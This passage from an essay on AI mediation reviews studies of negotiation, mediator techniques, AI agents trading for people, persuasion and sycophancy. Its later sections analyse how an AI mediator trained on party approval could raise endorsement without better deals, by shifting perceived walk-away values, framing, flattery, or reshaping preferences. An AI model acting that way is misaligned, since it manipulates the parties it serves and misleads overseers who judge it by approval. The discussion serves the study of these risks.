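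The findings on mediators' opinions look most like what hollow agreements would produce. Straight after the session, people whose mediators had offered more opinions and solutions were no less satisfied than anyone else. Months later, they were less satisfied with the outcome and less likely to say it was working, which an exit questionnaire would have missed. But only about half of the cases had ended in agreement, so for many of these people "the outcome" was a judge's decision. The analysis also had complete answers from only 87 people.

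Some of these results are probably flukes. The researchers ran 72 tests, comparing the three sets of techniques and the share of time in private meetings with 18 outcomes. Chance alone would make three or four of those tests statistically significant. Fifteen were, which is too many to dismiss, but it would be unwise to rely on any single result.

The coding also shows that the mediators rarely did what training courses emphasise. On average, naming the interest behind a demand made up about 1% of their coded actions. Asking for a reaction to a proposed solution, or whether an agreed list would take care of the situation, made up about 2%. Giving their own opinions made up 14%.

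#### Private meetings

In Maryland's small claims cases, people who spent more of the session in private meetings were more likely to say that the mediator had pressured them, controlled the outcome and kept important topics from coming up. They were also less satisfied with the outcome. Private meetings had no significant effect on whether the parties reached an agreement.

In the researchers' model, each extra tenth of the session spent in private was also associated with about 80% higher odds of a return to court for enforcement. That estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 14% to 180%, because the model fits 21 explanatory variables to 97 cases.

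Mediators may separate people when a case is already going badly. The researchers controlled for earlier calls to the police and for the parties' attitudes and behaviour, but they couldn't control for a mediator's hunch that a deal was about to collapse. The custody study also produced some opposite results. Parents who spent more time in private meetings were more likely to say that the mediator had listened without judging and had not kept important topics from coming up.

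How the mediator uses the meeting probably matters a lot. Two studies in Wissler's review looked at private meetings held before the mediation. When mediators used these meetings to build trust, more cases settled and the mediators saw less conflict between the parties afterwards. When they used them to get the parties to accept a proposal, settlement did not increase overall, and in employment cases it fell. So Adri's private chat with each party is a reasonable place to start, provided Adri uses it to find out what the party wants and not to sell a deal.

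#### Reality testing and other questions

Researchers have mostly studied whether reality testing gets cases settled. In Ohio civil cases, mediators who helped the parties evaluate their own case, for instance through reality testing, settled no more cases than mediators who didn't, but mediators who evaluated the case for the parties did settle more. Exploring the worst-case scenario was associated with more settlements in malpractice cases, while testing proposals made no difference in labour disputes.

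These numbers are weak evidence about hollow agreements. If a question reveals that Ben can't have his money by Friday, the deal should stop, at least until somebody changes the date. A technique that fixed some deals and stopped others might work as intended without changing the settlement rate.

The way a mediator asks seems to matter too. *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (Zubek and colleagues, 1992) drew on observations of 73 hearings at two community centres in New York State. It measured how far the result met both parties' goals, which is more informative than whether they signed. Results were better when mediators posed problems to be solved or challenged the parties to come up with new ideas, and worse when mediators asked embarrassing questions or pushed for agreement. The researchers suspected that stubborn parties had provoked the pushing,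 so it may have resulted from a bad session rather than caused it. Pruitt (1995) summed up ten years of this research in *Process and Outcome in Community Mediation*, concluding that the mediator's strongest tools are structuring the issues and challenging people to think about them.

Evidence about people absent from the negotiation comes from labour disputes, where negotiators answer to union members or senior managers. In one study, settlement was more likely when mediators asked negotiators to present a possible agreement to the people they represented. Simply suggesting that negotiators review their needs with those people had mixed results, and in one study it was associated with fewer settlements on the management side.

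#### Two styles of custody mediation

These studies all break mediation into separate techniques, while *The Settlement-Orientation vs. the Problem-Solving Style in Custody Mediation* (Kressel, Frontera and colleagues, 1994) compared overall styles of mediation. Settlement-oriented mediators wanted a deal regardless of its quality. They kept to a narrow set of issues, asked the parents little about their conflict or circumstances, and pushed proposals too early. Problem-solving mediators first tried to find out what was keeping the conflict going, then made proposals that took it into account.

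The problem-solvers' cases were more likely to settle, and fewer of them led to further court action. Their clients were more likely to say they got on better as parents. This fits the Buffalo finding that what happened in the session predicted long-term success better than the quality of the deal. However, the average number of court actions did not differ between the two styles, and many of these families had been fighting unusually hard. The settlement-oriented style did best in cases with little conflict.

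That result makes sense. Adri's immediate proposals may be fine in a dispute over a $3,000 deposit, but they would come much too soon in a bitter custody case.

#### What mediators say and what they do

Mediators' own accounts can't fill the gaps in this research. Lande quotes the psychologist Kenneth Kressel's later conclusion that the unspoken knowledge mediators act on is "often at striking variance with what practitioners consciously believe they are doing". A mediator who sincerely reports that she always tests the terms may do so in only one case out of three.

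In Kluwer Mediation Blog's *More on Field Based Mediation Research* (2019), a mediator who has often had observers in the room argues that their presence changes what happens, which makes it harder to collect replicable data. Golann (2000), in *Variations in Mediation*, partly avoided this problem by filming several professional mediators as they each tried to resolve the same dispute. The mediators can therefore be compared directly, but the dispute was an exercise, so the outcome had no real consequences for the participants.

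### What an assistant could notice in text

The parties met in person in all 47 studies that Wissler reviewed. None of the studies tested whether these checks work by telephone or online, let alone with an AI mediator. The table below therefore lists inferences, not findings, about which cues would still be present in writing.

| Fault | What text could show | What text would hide |
|---|---|---|
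| Interest nobody voiced | A party keeps returning to a subject that the draft leaves out | A change of voice or expression when the subject comes up |
| Terms that can't be carried out | Missing dates, sums that don't add up, no named payer | Whether the money is really in the account |
| Fatigue or pressure | Replies getting shorter, late hours, sudden acceptance after several refusals | Exhaustion, tears, somebody standing behind the party |
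| Absent person | "I'd have to ask my wife" | Who else is in the room, or who is typing |
| Words read differently | Two restatements that don't match | A puzzled look that the party never puts into words |

An AI mediator could do some of this better than a person. When Ana and Ben restate the deal in the same room, whoever goes second has heard the other's version and may unconsciously copy it. In separate chats, each can answer without seeing the other's response, and the AI mediator can compare the two line by line. Ben would write that the sign is coming down on Friday, and Ana wouldn't mention it. But either of them could undermine the comparison by pasting the draft back in or getting a chatbot to write the answer.

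An AI mediator could also deal with fatigue more cheaply. If Ben turns down three proposals and then accepts a worse one at 11.40 p.m., within seconds of seeing it, the AI can ask him to confirm in the morning. A human mediator can adjourn too, but bringing everyone back may mean paying for another day of mediation and taking another day off work.

Silence is harder to interpret. The Maryland observers recorded every time the whole room went quiet for more than ten seconds. These silences tended to occur in sessions where people accepted more solutions and blamed each other less, perhaps because they were reading the draft, so silence is not necessarily a sign of doubt. In a chat, a ten-second gap means nothing, and a two-hour gap could mean that Ben is having second thoughts or that he is busy with something else. The assistant would have to ask him, and he might not say.

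## Whether parties know what they want and can tell when they have it

Ben might also answer honestly and be wrong. Stated-interest satisfaction requires him to know his priorities before the talks start, and reflective endorsement requires him to recognise a good settlement once he has one. Psychologists have found many mistakes at both stages, and recent experiments with AI assistants give a better idea of how much they matter.

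### Mistakes before the deal

Most people start a negotiation with a wrong idea of what the other side wants. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators expected the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Researchers call this the fixed-pie assumption, because it treats every gain for one side as a loss for the other. Ben wants the cash more than anything, so he may assume that Ana does too. He might then give up both the lease and the name to get it, when she would have settled for the lease.

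Negotiators do learn, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who worked out the other side's interests early earned more than those who did so later. Thompson and Hastie report in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* that the same assumption turned up in people's comments when they thought aloud. People in that research who overlooked the chance for joint gains also did worse.

Sometimes both sides want the same thing and don't notice. Suppose Ana and Ben would each like to close the café at the end of June, but each assumes the other wants to stay open through August. They compromise on the end of July, which suits neither. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people pervasively made agreements that were worse for both sides than another they could easily have reached. Some people settled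 for a worse deal even after realising that their interests were compatible. Thompson and Hastie also found that failing to notice shared interests was unrelated to the fixed-pie assumption, so someone who is good at spotting trades may still miss a point on which everybody agrees.

These findings are a bigger problem for people bargaining by themselves than for stated-interest satisfaction. Ben misjudges Ana's priorities, but an AI mediator that has asked both of them doesn't need him to guess. It would see that both had written "end of June". This is one of the best arguments for using a mediator of any kind.

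Another common error affects what Ben himself wants. People tend to value a concession less once the other side has offered it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes an experiment in which Americans were much less favourable to an arms-reduction plan when researchers attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev rather than to President Reagan. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, point out that a negotiator who makes no concessions ends up with an impasse, but the opponent discounts any concession the negotiator does make. If Ana offers Ben the joint statement, he may start wondering what she gets out of it, and its value to him may drop from 20 points to 10.

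A score based on Ben's earlier list wouldn't reflect this drop. People who favour stated interests can reasonably call that a strength, since the statement would have the same words whoever suggested it. But an offer can also contain information. If Ana hands over the café's web address without argument, the registration may expire next week. Ben's discount is a mistake only if he would give it up after checking.

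Even people who know exactly what everything is worth to them can do badly when they negotiate many issues at once. In Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), 32 people played a tenant negotiating with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues, using a table that showed what every option was worth to them. Their results held up with as many as three issues and fell sharply after that. The obvious compromise was often a poor one. On who should pay for utilities, for instance, the middle option was worth 120 points to the two sides together, while a less obvious one was worth 135. A display that estimated which terms the landlord would accept helped people do better. These tenants only had to use the priorities the researchers gave them, whereas a real tenant also has to work out what those priorities are.

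### Priorities before and after a dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, by James Hale and Jonathan Gratch, is relevant because the participants chose their own priorities. In the experiment, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and thinks the wrong one arrived. The seller refuses a refund and says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other.

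A total of 164 people played the seller. The language model GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted disputes heated enough to need a mediator. Some sellers had an AI mediator running on GPT-5, some had a human mediator from the same crowdsourcing platform, and the rest had none. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away.

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review, and apologies. Sellers could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they had marked as important, and both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points. Hale and Gratch calculated each side's score and the joint score as in the café example. A partial refund counted as half a refund, and walking away counted as zero for both sides.

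They also needed a measure of how much room there was for trades, which they call integrative potential. If **b** is the buyer's list of points and **s** is the seller's, then:

IP = 1 − (**b** · **s**) / (|**b**| |**s**|)

The top of the fraction is the two sides' points on each issue, multiplied together and summed across issues. The bottom corrects for the overall size of each list. The measure is 0 if both sides have the same priorities and approaches 1 as their priorities diverge.

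The AI buyer always put 57 points on the refund, 14 on keeping its own review, 16 on getting the seller's review removed, and 13 on an apology. On the same four issues, the average seller put about 39, 30, 16 and 15. The integrative potential of those two lists is only 0.08, because both sides care most about the refund. A seller who put 70 points on getting the buyer's review removed and 10 on each of the other issues would raise it to 0.59. If she gave the refund and got the review removed, the two would gain 57 + 70 = 127 points between them. If she kept the money and the buyer kept its review, they would gain only 10 + 14 = 24. Ana and Ben's first lists have an integrative potential of 0.35.

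Even with the unmediated disputes included, there was no clear difference in how often people reached a deal:

| | Disputes | Walked away | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

Chance alone would produce gaps this large about half the time. Sellers with a human mediator did slightly worse than sellers without one, but the mediators were novices with a short page of instructions, so this result is not evidence against professional mediators.

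The result on joint gains is more encouraging but not solid. The AI mediator's advantage over the human ones grew as integrative potential rose, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The same pattern was significant for the seller's points alone (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). Walking away counted as zero, so these totals combine how often people reached a deal with how good the deal was. One plausible explanation is that the AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

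After the dispute, which took place in one short chat, the sellers stated their priorities again. The correlation between the order of their priorities before and after averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed the order. With four issues, a seller who swapped her top two priorities and also her bottom two would score 0.6, so the average seller changed her order by about that much.

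This is a problem for stated-interest satisfaction, because the scores were based on the earlier points, which the mediators also relied on. If a seller cares most about the refund when the dispute starts but most about the review when it ends, a mediator who protected her from giving a refund may have put the wrong interest first.

But the correlation alone doesn't show why the lists changed. Some sellers may have discovered what mattered to them by arguing about it, as Ben did during his evenings at home. Others may have played down whatever they had failed to get. Many may never have had firm views about an imaginary jersey, and filled in the form a little differently the second time. The sellers had entered their priorities twice before the dispute began, once in a survey and once on the chat platform. Comparing those two entries would show how much people's answers vary without a dispute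 in between.

Real disputants probably have firmer priorities about a business they have run for years, though they also have more to learn about what losing it will be like. The 0.58 is best taken as a reason not to treat a single list as final.

### Feelings about a deal

People also judge a deal by more than its terms. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) put the question in their title, *What do people value when they negotiate?*, to students, members of the public and professional negotiators. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation experts sorted into four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. The researchers call these feelings subjective value, and their questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, covers all four groups. On it, Ben might give a high mark for the cash and a low one for whether Ana listened to him.

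These feelings matter even to someone who cares only about the terms, because they predict later behaviour. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, both for themselves and jointly with their counterpart, even after controlling for their first-round earnings. In a 2009 study, Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff followed people who had negotiated real job offers. Subjective value predicted their satisfaction with the job and the pay a year later, while the economic terms had no apparent effect.

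None of this proves that the feelings caused the later success. Confident people may feel good after most negotiations, do well in the next one, and like their jobs. In the two-round study, subjective value predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, but their actual results did not. That makes sense if they valued being treated well, but it also means that people who came away with little were apparently about as willing to face the same opponent as people who came away with a lot. So good feelings may be decent evidence that the relationship is intact but poor evidence that the terms were any good.

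People are sometimes less satisfied with better terms. Suppose Ben advertises the café's espresso machine for $2,000 and the first caller says yes. He gets his full price, but he will probably wish he had asked for $2,500. If the caller had haggled him down to $1,800, he might have been happy with the deal. In 2002, Adam Galinsky and colleagues found that negotiators were less satisfied when the other side accepted their first offer at once than when they had to work for a deal, even if the quick deal was better for them. Those with the quick deal were more likely to think about how they could have done better.

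Ben's regret is partly reasonable. A caller who says yes at once might well have paid more, and Ben is right to learn from that for next time. But he is $200 better off than he would have been after the haggling, and if he filled in a questionnaire that day, he would rank the two sales the wrong way round. He needs some idea of what similar machines sell for. If $2,000 turns out to be a good price, his regret should fade, which is why his verdict counts towards reflective endorsement only after he has had the facts and some time.

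### Trading through agents at Anthropic

Few people ever find out what a different negotiator would have got for them, but the participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came close. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

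Anthropic ran this market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The deals were real in only one of the all-Opus runs. Agents in that run struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. The other three runs were only for comparison.

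People represented by the weaker model got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus agent sold for $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. These differences are noticeable because half of the deals were for $12 or less. One seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and for $38 when represented by Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

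Anthropic then showed the participants the results of all four runs, without telling them which was real or which model they'd had. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly but not significantly higher with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

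That may well be true, but these numbers don't establish it. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant. Since 17 preferred Opus, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Participants also ranked whole collections of purchases and sales. The average person took part in five or six deals, so the worse prices probably cost a Haiku user around $14 in total. Someone could easily notice that and still prefer the run in which the agent found a book they had been meaning to read.

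The fairness ratings are also hard to interpret. If one end of the scale meant that the deal favored the buyer and the other that it favored the seller, a person whose agent overpaid for one item and sold another for too little could rate both deals as unfair and still average 4. Also, $38 and $65 could both be fair prices for a broken bike. The seller would have done better with $65, but participants were asked to rate the fairness of the deal, not how well they had done.

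The best evidence about what people can recognise comes from a single purchase. When one employee collected his goods, he found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic's researchers found it a little uncanny that Claude had modelled his taste so accurately. The agent would have earned an excellent score for getting him a snowboard he liked, even though the value of a snowboard depends a lot on whether you already have one. Few people would think to list their possessions in a ten-minute interview.

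He could see what was wrong without anyone running a second market, but the seller of the bike could not tell from the $38 price that another agent would have got $65. People seem to be much better at noticing that they have the wrong thing than that they agreed to the wrong price, because a price only looks wrong next to another one.

### Keeping control

The choice of assistant raises the same problem. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Every player started with the same number of coloured chips, but the colours were worth different amounts to each player, and nobody could see the others' values. Players took turns offering swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and kept part of their gains as a bonus.

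Each group played three games with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on the same model, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

When asked which they would choose if they played again, 44% of participants picked the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. But access to the adviser was associated with a rise of only 0.6 percentage points in the share of available gains that groups captured, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 8.4 for the delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI had captured 53.7% of the gains available to them.

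Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons (p = 0.10). The comparison groups also came from that earlier study, Qian, Zhu and colleagues' *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), rather than from the same random assignment. The delegate's advantage is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that needs another experiment.

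The adviser's suggestions were good, but many of them never reached the other players. People used the adviser for only about 55% of their offers, and they altered 29% of the offers it suggested, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their own offer after hearing from the coach. When they had to accept or reject someone else's offer, they stuck to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite. Time pressure probably explains some of this, since players had only 60 seconds for a turn and the model took more than ten seconds to reply.

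Zhu and colleagues suggest that the players were protecting something the score leaves out. Small, even-looking swaps can show that a person is trustworthy and will return a favour, which matters a lot among colleagues. This explanation is less convincing for strangers who played a single session under names like Bear and Bird. In the earlier study, people's offers also fitted norms of fairness, but other players rejected them more often than language models rejected each other's offers. If even swaps were meant to build goodwill, they didn't do it very well. Players may still have brought the habit from settings where it works.

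Control is a better candidate for what the score omits. One participant who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." The estimated benefit of delegate access to an individual player was about 65 cents on an average bonus of $4.50, and it wasn't statistically significant either. Many people would pay that much to make their own decisions for an hour.

In the games where the delegate was available, players who never used it earned slightly more than those who did. Skilled players may have been more likely to go without it, so this doesn't show that delegating was a bad idea, but it does make refusing look less like an error. The clearest gain with the delegate was in the group's total, while in the survey each player said which assistant they wanted for themselves. A player can prefer the adviser without being mistaken if most of the benefit of delegating goes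 to the other two players.

However, nobody had told the players how well the AI performed, so they couldn't have weighed 65 cents against control. The most common reason people gave for preferring the adviser was that it was effective, but the available evidence suggests that access to it barely improved their results. Those people seem to have misjudged how much it helped them, whatever else they valued.

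### Misjudged outcomes or missing values

When a party is happy with a deal that scores badly, or unhappy with one that scores well, the party may have misjudged the outcome or may care about something the score omits. It is risky to assume either explanation in every case. An evaluator who always assumes the party is mistaken can dismiss any complaint, including Ben's about the joint statement. If evaluators instead always assume the score is incomplete, they can never find fault with a deal that somebody likes, even if the tenant who signed for $200 is delighted because she still thinks she would have lost in court.

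We can tell them apart by giving the party the missing fact and seeing whether the verdict changes, which is a small practical version of the informed-preference tests that philosophers have proposed. If the seller of the bike is annoyed to learn that the same buyer would have paid $65, he had misjudged the deal, but if he says he would rather not squeeze a colleague, he values something that the price leaves out. At least one participant in Project Deal told Claude in advance that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", so a lower price might have been part of what he wanted.

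Neither experiment went this far. Anthropic came closer by showing participants all four sets of results, but participants ranked all four at once and didn't know that the agents differed. Zhu and colleagues could have told players how much each kind of help had earned them and then asked again which they preferred. Some of the 44% would probably have switched to the delegate, and those who didn't would have shown that they valued control more than the extra money.

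Without that step, the evidence suggests that people mostly seem to misjudge prices and how well an assistant performs, because they have nothing to compare their result with. When they have feelings about control, the relationship or how the other side treated them, the score is more likely to be incomplete. *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* argues that negotiators should care about such feelings because they have objective consequences, and the follow-up of job offers supports this.

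Parties can add some of these missing values, including control, to their lists beforehand. This is harder for things that only come up during the talks. Ben can't decide beforehand how much it will bother him if Ana spends the whole session looking at her phone.

Ben could correct his mistake about the café's name just by thinking about it. But if Ana had been willing to give him the name, all the cash and $5,000 of her own to keep the lease, he couldn't have discovered that just by thinking about his settlement.

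## Whether an assistant can produce the approval it is judged by

Someone would have to tell Ben about Ana's $5,000. An AI mediator that has talked to both of them is well placed to do that, but also to make him like a settlement he has no good reason to like.

Suppose a company trains its AI mediator to get high endorsement from the parties. By Ben's second list, the deal he signed is worth 65 points, 25 more than the 40 he would get by walking away. The AI mediator could raise that difference to 40 points by finding the joint statement and proposing the deal worth 80. It could also do so by keeping the same terms and convincing him that walking away is worth only 25. If Ben's enthusiasm depends on how far the deal beats the alternative, he will give an evaluator the same answer in both cases, although only the better deal benefits him.

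An assistant can learn to win the parties' approval without proposing better settlements, even if nobody intends it to. Training on endorsement strengthens whatever raised endorsement during training, and a developer who looks only at survey results can't tell whether the settlements improved or the assistant swayed the parties. Endorsement is a plausible training target, since the Habermas Machine already chose its statements by predicted endorsement.

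### Raising approval without improving the deal

An AI mediator can influence whether the parties approve a settlement just by choosing what to mention. It can also describe the same offer to a tenant as getting half her deposit back this week or as letting her landlord keep $1,500. If it praises Ben for being the reasonable one, refusing starts to feel out of character. It can also make refusing more awkward. On Adri, the parties see each other's votes, so someone with doubts may not want to be the one delaying the settlement.

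The most effective way for an assistant to produce approval is probably to change what a party thinks walking away is worth, because most people don't know. In the Claudius experiment that Wolters Kluwer published, the model that suggested the settlement figure had also estimated the odds at trial, so a party who wondered whether the figure was fair would be comparing it with another number from the same model. Grippa (2025), a practising mediator, writes in *AI and mediation* that clients are more likely to listen to settlement values backed by data.

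The deposit dispute shows how much this could matter. The tenant claims $3,000, a day in court would cost each side $500, and they settle for $1,500.

| What the parties have heard | Tenant's walk-away value | Landlord's walk-away value | What each thinks the settlement gains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: the tenant has an even chance | $1,000 | $2,000 | $500 |
| From the AI mediator, in private: "you have a 30% chance" | $400 | $2,600 | $1,100 |
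| From their own AI advisers: "you have a 70% chance" | $1,600 | $1,400 | –$100 |

In the second row, the AI mediator has more than doubled what each party thinks it gained, without changing the payment. The third row shows the opposite problem.

### How far AI can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat. AI moved people by about 13 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research,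 and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

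An AI mediator would also know what each party had confided to it, and could use this to tailor its messages. It is less clear whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one study that found a significant benefit and another that found only small effects.

The most reassuring result comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. The second was an ordinary chatbot, and the third was the same except that a single openly persuasive conversation followed. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations,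 compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have the open conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world.

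This is reassuring about elections, but much less so about mediation. Ben has come to the AI mediator to talk about the café, so the subject comes up in every message. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their conversations, with a median of 14 minutes of sustained text, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, but an ordinary mediation already involves conversations like these.

Ben may still be harder to persuade than a stranger with a weakly held opinion about policy, because he has money at stake and knows the café. In the British experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but it was still about five points.

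AI can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI mediator could therefore probably persuade someone to sign a settlement, but it would have more trouble getting them to keep up payments for a year.

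### Approval as a reward for agreeing

Persuasion changes what Ben thinks of the deal. Flattery can raise his rating of the mediator while leaving his view of the deal unchanged or worse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI system's tendency to agree with users and validate them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic AI felt about one point more in the right than those who used the other, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its answers 9% higher and trusted it more. The study measured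 people's stated willingness to make amends and did not check whether they later did.

If people approve more of an assistant that agrees with them, they may also approve less of an accurate one. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right in the end 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Satisfaction was 3.8 out of 5 with the accurate version and 4.4 with the ordinary one, and participants found the accurate version less respectful than any of the others.

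Tone may explain part of this, because the instructions changed how warmly the model spoke as well as how readily it agreed. The sycophantic versions also scored no higher than the ordinary one, so extra flattery may add little. In another part of the study, people wrote emails complaining about the wrong headphones or noisy neighbours, and the final emails were about equally good whichever of the four versions gave feedback. Judging the versions by user satisfaction would still have marked down the one that best resisted pressure to give a wrong answer.

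People may knowingly choose flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people given a choice picked the sycophantic AI because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

Real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of the moderately or severely risky ones more often than average.

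A smaller set of conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. Many of those users said they regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me".

The second result is partly circular, since the signs of harm often included the regret itself. The researchers also saw only regret that users expressed in the same conversation, so the result can't replace asking people a month later. The contrast is still useful, because people withdrew their approval when they noticed that something had gone wrong, and someone who believes a falsehood usually hasn't noticed. If the tenant wrongly thinks she would have lost in court, her endorsement may be sincere and may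 remain so for years.

### Preferences that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. Ordinary models of an AI system's task assume one fixed reward function, which assigns a score to each thing the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the system's own actions can change. Someone then has to decide which state of mind does the scoring:

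- Initial reward scores every step by θ₀, the person's state of mind at the start. Stated-interest satisfaction works like this.
- Real-time reward scores each step by θₜ, the state of mind at that moment. This is close to asking Ben how satisfied he is throughout the session.
- Final reward scores everything by the state of mind at the end. Endorsement works like this, and so, roughly, does the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers.

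In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob rates the first one at –100, but once he believes, he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises real-time reward will convert him if it has at least three steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first. Under final reward, one step is enough, because only the converted Bob's rating counts. Carroll and colleagues call this carte blanche for influence.

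Going back to initial reward doesn't solve the problem, because it would hold Ben to his first list forever, including the 25 points for a name he had no use for. Ben's evenings at home and an AI mediator's sales pitch both change one list into another, and the mathematics can't show which list is right. The same equations could describe a man falling for a conspiracy theory or a man learning something worthwhile.

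One of their proposals avoids choosing. They call an AI system's behaviour, π, unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where π₀ means doing nothing and EU_θ is the expected total score as judged from state of mind θ. In other words, the person must do at least as well as without the system, whichever of their possible selves is judging.

Ben's signed deal passes because it scores 85 on his first list and 65 on his second, both above the 40 points for no deal. Suppose instead that an AI mediator convinces him that the café's name is a brand worth 60 points, and then gives him only the name. He may be delighted, but this deal fails because it scores 25 on his first list.

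The deal with the joint statement also passes, at 60 and 80, so the test can't show which of the two good deals is better. More seriously, it can rule out too much. Carroll and colleagues concede that doing nothing is sometimes the only option that passes. The test would also block honest corrections. A tenant who arrives believing that she has a 90% chance in court values walking away at $2,200. If the AI mediator shows her that the odds are even, and she gladly takes $1,500, her earlier self would still count that as a $700 loss. For mediation, it would make more sense to apply the test to what people value and to check their factual beliefs against the facts.

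### When a party's own adviser lowers approval

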